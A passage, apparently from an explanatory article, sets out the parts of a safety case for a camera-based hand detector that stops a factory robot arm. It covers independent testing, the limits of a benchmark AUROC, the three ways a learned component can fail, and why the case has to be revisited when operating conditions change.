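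3. **The operating conditions.** The team lists the lighting, clothing, products, temperatures and camera positions for which the requirement applies.
4. **The evidence.** Testers who did not build the monitor use recordings that its developers have never had. The recordings cover the listed conditions and include natural events as well as staged ones. For dangerous movements, an artificial hand can replace a real one.
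5. **The response.** Measurements show that the arm stops in time from every position and with every load. Other tests show that it stops if the camera or computer fails, and that stopping does not keep a trapped hand trapped.
6. **Operation and updates.** Someone reviews alarms, near misses and bypasses, and decides when the evidence no longer applies.

An AUROC from a public benchmark could contribute to the fourth part, mainly as a reason to choose one detector over another for further testing. It can't provide the miss rate at the site's threshold, and it isn't relevant to the other five parts.

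Hodge and colleagues also distinguish three reasons why a learned component may fail, each requiring a different response. The situation may be outside the operating conditions, such as a visitor's child reaching over the conveyor. The team can then keep children out, or extend the conditions and test again. The situation may be within the conditions but rare in the training data, such as a hand in a glove that few workers wear, in which case more recordings could help. Finally, the detector may have failed to learn the situation despite having enough examples, in which case the team may need a different model.

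Hodge and colleagues stress that the safety case has to remain valid for as long as the system is in use. If the factory switches from cans to glass jars, the operating conditions no longer match those in the safety case, the camera images contain new reflections, and a dropped product can cut someone. The team would have to go back to the first part of the argument, even if the detector's score on its original test set had not changed.
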